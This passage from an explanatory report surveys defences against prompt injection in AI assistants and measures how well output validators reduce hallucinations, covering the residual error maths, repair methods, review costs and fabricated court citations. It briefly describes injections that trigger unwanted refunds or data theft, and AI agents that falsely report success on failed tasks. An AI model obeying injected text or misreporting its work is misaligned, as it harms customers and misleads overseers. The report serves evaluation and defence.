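No attack succeeded against CaMeL in any of three comparisons, but CaMeL left many tasks unfinished. Chen and colleagues found that it completed 30% of tasks, compared with 80% without a defence, and used almost five times as many tokens. He and colleagues measured a smaller loss of about 20%. Wang and colleagues found that it completed 24.7% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 67.0% without a defence. It completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, where the right next step often depends on what the assistant has just read. CaMeL may do better in practice than these figures suggest, because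 He, Wang and their colleagues were promoting rival methods and stronger models might plan better.

Simpler limits can have much smaller drawbacks. The shop can build its refund tool so that it pays only the card the customer used, and never more than she paid. An injection might still trigger a refund she didn't ask for, but it couldn't send the money to a stranger. An operator can also prevent data theft by removing any one of the three conditions it requires, for example by blocking an assistant that reads strangers' emails from sending anything out. These limits work even when nobody recognises the attack. They don't stop the assistant from telling a customer something false, so the shop still has to check the assistant's answers about refunds.

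## How far validation reduces the errors that reach users

The share of wrong answers among those customers read depends on the validator's recall, how often the assistant is wrong, how many good answers the validator blocks, and what the software does with a flagged draft. High recall on a benchmark is therefore not enough by itself to keep that share low.

### From a benchmark score to a residual error rate

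For a base rate $b$, a recall $r$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the residual error rate is

$$\frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r)+(1-b)(1-f)}$$

In Korean research on financial chatbots, Cho and colleagues found a base rate of 21.9% in a field test. On their benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 0.839 and wrongly flagged about 45 of the 404 good answers, a false-alarm rate of 0.111.

Suppose an operator ran this judge on 10,000 of the chatbot's answers and blocked everything it flagged.

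| | Bad answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1,837 | 867 | 2,704 |
| Delivered | 353 | 6,943 | 7,296 |
| Total | 2,190 | 7,810 | 10,000 |

The error rate among delivered answers would be about 4.8%, less than a quarter of what it was. But more than a quarter of customers would get no answer, and about 870 of the blocked answers would have been fine.

If only 1% of 10,000 answers were bad, the judge would stop 84 of the 100 bad answers but also block about 1,100 good ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. The error rate among answers that reach users would fall from 1% to 0.2%.

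The operator could have the assistant redraft flagged answers instead of blocking them. If the new drafts were wrong as often as the first ones and went through the same check, the residual rate would stay at 4.8% and more customers would get an answer. The new drafts would probably be wrong more often, though, because hard questions are more likely to be flagged.

### Planted errors and natural ones

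The recall of 0.839 was measured on errors that researchers planted in good answers. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces another such benchmark, justifies planting errors on the grounds that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label. But planted errors reflect the procedure that made them. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, warns that results on planted errors do not necessarily carry over to natural failures.

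The Korean results vary with the source of the errors. Averaged over the five error types, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 89% of the errors in the half of the benchmark built with GPT-4o and 76% in the half built with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. The formula then gives residual rates of 3.4% and 7.0%. The results also depend on the mix of errors. Weighting the judge's results by how often each type occurred in the field test gives a recall of about 80% and a residual rate of 5.8%. These adjustments don't account for the possibility that natural errors are harder to spot than planted ones of the same type.

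False alarms can also be more common outside the benchmark. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on planted errors in reviews of scientific papers, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews from the NeurIPS conference. People had found that 20 of these (1.7%) misstated the paper. A tuned version of the open model Qwen3-32B caught all 20, but it also flagged 252 of the other 1,141 reviews (22%). In tests with planted errors, a version of the same model trained on NeurIPS reviews had a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Some of the extra false alarms occurred because reviewers had repeated exaggerated claims from the papers.

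About 7% of the tuned model's flags were correct, much as in the 1% example. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training, caught 17 of the 20 errors with only 3 false alarms, so 85% of its flags were correct. A low base rate is manageable, then, if the false-alarm rate is low enough. With only 20 errors, though, the recall estimate for either model could be far off. The reviewers also made these errors themselves, so the test doesn't measure how well the detectors find an assistant's hallucinations.

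### Systems with and without a validator

A more direct test is to run the same system with and without its validator. *EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) did this with an assistant that tutors beginners in programming. Its validator splits a draft answer into claims and retrieves three passages of course material for each. A small separate model then estimates whether any passage supports the claim. If more than 20% of the claims lack support, the assistant writes a second draft. If that fails too, it declines to answer and offers guidance.

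The researchers ran each version on 600 questions that instructors and teaching assistants had written for the test.

| Version | Unsupported claims | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model as validator | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Assistant's own model as validator | 7.7% | 87.4% |
| No validator | 10.0% | 86.8% |

Removing the validator raised the rate of unsupported claims from 4.9% to 10.0%, and the margins of error don't overlap. Three graduate teaching assistants rated the answers in shuffled order, without labels showing which system wrote them. They agreed well on correctness, but the paper gives no agreement figure for hallucination.

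The validator lets some errors through by design. If one of five claims lacks support, the draft passes, because 20% is within the limit. Part of the improvement may also come from the assistant declining to answer, since a refusal makes few claims that could be wrong. The paper doesn't separate answers that the second draft improved from refusals.

*VeriSim* (2026), which tests medical AI on simulated patients, reports a larger effect. Across 2,100 conversations, the hallucination rate was 24.2% with no control, 17.8% with instructions in the prompt and 6.7% with a verifier that checks against retrieved facts. A judge model scored the conversations, and people confirmed its reliability on 300 of them. In a separate test on 200 claims, the verifier caught 90% of fabrications. At that recall, simply removing what the verifier caught would have left a rate of about 2.4% to 3%. The measured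 rate was higher, possibly because rewritten text contained new fabrications, errors are harder to catch in full conversations, or the two tests count errors differently.

A validator can also correct a model's reasoning while the model is still writing, as the checker in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) does. The checker raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0% on the model it helped most. Accuracy improved by 6 to 10 percentage points among the answers it flagged and didn't measurably change among the rest. The overall gain is therefore the gain among flagged answers multiplied by the share of answers flagged. On the smallest model, the checker flagged only about a fifth of answers, and accuracy rose by 1.4 points.

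*Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) provides a fourth comparison. It describes an assistant on NetEase Cloud Music that builds playlists from written requests. The assistant can misread a request, for example by taking "Africa" for the continent when the user means the song by Toto. Before searching for tracks, the software checks the assistant's interpretation against the music catalogue. On the relevant part of a 298-query test set, this check reduced the rate of misidentified songs and artists from 17.4% to 9.6%. The test set deliberately included many difficult requests, so neither rate describes ordinary use.

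| Study | What it counted | Without the check | With the check | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriSim* | Hallucinations | 24.2% | 6.7% | 72% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Unsupported claims | 10.0% | 4.9% | 51% |
| Wang and colleagues | Misidentified songs and artists | 17.4% | 9.6% | 45% |
| *Catch It Where It Happens*, best model | Wrong answers | 37.6% | 32.0% | 15% |

The Korean calculation predicts a 78% reduction, more than any of these studies measured. The tasks differ too much for an average to be useful, but errors will probably fall by less than the validator's benchmark recall.

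How much error remains also depends on what the check can establish. *Can You Check That?* (2026) measured how often outputs that passed automatic checks were wrong in four computer-networking tasks. None were wrong when the task was finding contradictions between network rules, which logic can prove. When the task was translating written requests into network policies, 5.6% were wrong, because the checks caught invented names and missing clauses but couldn't prove that the policy had the intended meaning. The error rate was 14.4% for routing code and 28% to 30% for interpreting log files.

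### Repairing a flagged answer

When a validator finds an unsupported claim, the software can delete it, replace it with text from the source, or have a model rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared all three methods on RAGTruth, the collection of answers in which people marked the unsupported words. The detector flagged 916 of 2,700 test answers. A verifier then checked 7,926 claims from those answers and sent 3,014 for repair.

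In one case, the assistant wrote that a woman had been arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while rewriting kept the prison term and dropped the date.

Three judge models then assessed whether each full answer still contained anything unsupported.

| Repair | Claims kept | Still faulty, Qwen judge | Still faulty, Llama judge | Still faulty, Gemma judge |
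|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace it with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite it | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods the same way. Deletion removed the most errors and the most content, leaving 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. But their estimates of the size of the effect varied widely. Gemma flagged errors in nearly everything, including 98% of the answers that people had marked as clean before any repair. The ranking is therefore much better established than any of the percentages.

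The pipeline also edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that people had marked as clean, because people had marked no error in 60% of the claims the verifier flagged. Some of these edits may have been justified, since RAGTruth's original annotators missed many errors. Nobody assessed whether the repaired answers were still useful, and deleting text will improve almost any hallucination score.

Repairs can also introduce mistakes. When the assistant made an unsupported claim about a restaurant's atmosphere, the replacement method swapped in a sentence about the menu being too scattered. That sentence came from the source, so it would pass a faithfulness check, but it had no information about the atmosphere.

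A system can repair only the answers its detector flags. People had marked errors in 943 of the 2,700 answers, and the detector missed 203 of those answers. Even perfect repair of everything it flagged would have left 7.5% of all answers with a known error, down from 34.9%.

### Evidence from live products

Few published studies measure what a validator does in a live product, and randomised tests that switch only the validator on and off are especially scarce. A test of Melo, which powers a NetEase playlist feature, comes close, but it measured the value of the whole product. For more than a month in spring 2026, NetEase randomly gave half of about one million users access to the feature and the other half no access. A measure of retention rose by more than two percentage points, and a measure of engagement by more than a minute. The researchers tested the checks only offline, because Melo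 can't run without the product around it.

A single check is difficult to test live when it rarely acts. One of Melo's checks asks for a new search when the first finds too few suitable tracks. It acted in only 5.8% of test sessions, too few for any effect to show up in figures averaged over all users. To detect an effect, an operator would have to label a sample of answers from each test group, which takes far more work than counting clicks.

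*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) registered its measures in advance and ran a checker on a working AI agent for 12 days. The checker raised no flags, so its precision was undefined, and the paper rightly reports none. People also found no failures of the relevant kind during those days. The trial shows that the checker raised no false alarms during that period, but it provides no evidence that the checker prevents errors.

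### What validation costs

A stricter validator blocks more good answers. Hossain and colleagues varied the share of unsupported claims that their tutor's validator allowed. They counted any safe answer that the software refused or redrafted as an over-refusal.

| Unsupported claims tolerated | Hallucinated claims | Over-refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 87.9% |
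| 20% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 90.1% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 88.8% |

An operator who looked only at hallucinations would have chosen the strictest setting, which had the fewest hallucinated claims but also the lowest share of correct answers.

The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the Korean judge and a base rate of 1%, blocking makes sense only if delivering a bad answer does at least 13 times as much harm as withholding a good one. That ratio is plausible for mortgage advice but not for a question about shirt sizes. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) recommends setting the threshold from the cost of review and a realistic base rate, because most live answers are well supported. It also advises against letting its detector block anything without human review.

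Checks also add delay. Melo's catalogue checks added about four seconds to the typical request, and a session that triggered a new search took about 16 seconds longer. NetEase can tolerate this because users see tracks appear while the software is still working. A customer waiting for a one-line answer about a refund might be less patient.

The new searches could also lose part of what the user asked for. One user wanted slow 1960s rock sung in Mongolian by women. The first search found nothing, and the second returned a full playlist of Mongolian-flavoured rock but dropped the decade, language, female singers and tempo. The software counts this as a recovery. When the researchers checked the recovered sessions by hand, 23% had lost a core part of the request.

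The amount of computing required varies with the design. *GROUND* (2026), an assistant that answers business questions from a company's database, used five times as many tokens as a model working alone and took 1.3 times as long. The validator accounted for little of the increase, since it triggered a revision on only 9 of 82 questions. Most of the extra tokens came from a long prompt containing the company's definitions, which the operator could store and reuse at a lower price.

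Human review is probably the largest expense for many operators. If an employee needed two minutes per flagged answer, the 2,704 flags in the Korean example would take about 90 hours. At a base rate of 1%, the employee would spend 39 hours on about 1,180 flags to find 84 bad answers.

A better detector saves much of that time. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for cases in which an AI agent reports success on a task it has failed. When each method could flag only 10% of runs, a trained detector found 72% of these false successes and the best judge model found 13%. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms, so out of 100 runs, a reviewer would read ten, find five false successes and miss about two others in the remaining 90.

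### How well people catch what is left

Reviewers make mistakes as well. Suppose employees check the 2,704 flagged answers in the Korean example and judge 90% of each kind correctly. They release 780 good answers but also 184 bad ones, which raises the residual error rate from 4.8% to 6.5%. That may be acceptable in order to serve about 960 more customers, but this kind of human review makes the delivered answers less accurate because the reviewers see only answers that the software would otherwise have blocked.

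Ninety percent may be optimistic. RAGTruth's first annotators, whose whole task was to find errors, still marked only a tenth as many as a later group did, though the later group may have used stricter rules.

There is little direct evidence on whether reviewers would be less careful if an answer carried a label saying that software had checked it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which 552 US adults practised checking health claims in three groups, two of which had an AI assistant. In a short test, the group that saw the assistant's verdict first judged 88.6% of claims correctly with the verdict and 69.2% without it. For the group that saw the evidence first, the figures were 92.1% and 64.3%.

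These gaps suggest that participants depended on the assistant, but tiredness could also explain them because the claims without a verdict always came last. The paper warns against reading the gaps as an effect of the verdict. The assistant's verdicts were always correct, yet participants who saw them still gave the wrong answer about one time in ten, which suggests that they didn't follow the assistant blindly. To find out whether a "checked" label makes people careless, researchers would have to put it on some wrong answers.

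Help from AI may also make people worse at checking over time. *Althea* (2026) cites an experiment in which talking to a persuasive AI about news stories immediately improved people's accuracy, but four weeks later they were worse at spotting false stories unaided. If that holds for employees, an operator should regularly measure the share of errors reviewers catch, for example by slipping known errors into their queue.

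### Fabricated citations in court filings

Some errors survive because nobody does a check that takes a minute or two. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Anyone could have found the problem by looking up the cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project that compare citations with court records.

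The problem continued anyway. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions in the database in late December 2025, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

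Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes, but some involve professionals. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled on a lawyer who had cited five fabricated cases, and the database lists a penalty of $17,200 and a referral to the bar. The same month, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist. In some entries the tool was a specialist legal product. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems with retrieval, so the output of these products still needs to be checked.

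New cases appear to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, but part of the fall may be a delay in finding cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, 1,390 of the 2,334 cases date from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. The 944 older cases are about 230 more than the whole database contained in late December, so Charlotin must have added many older decisions afterwards. The recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

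The database shows that fabricated citations keep reaching judges. It also shows who made the mistakes and what penalties followed. It can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers caught before filing. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate British tracker, reached 100 in October, but that total includes suspected cases. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

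Looking up a case also catches only the simplest error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The next day, the opposing lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying its citations. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Both versions would have passed a search for the case names, and only someone who read the decisions could have found the error.
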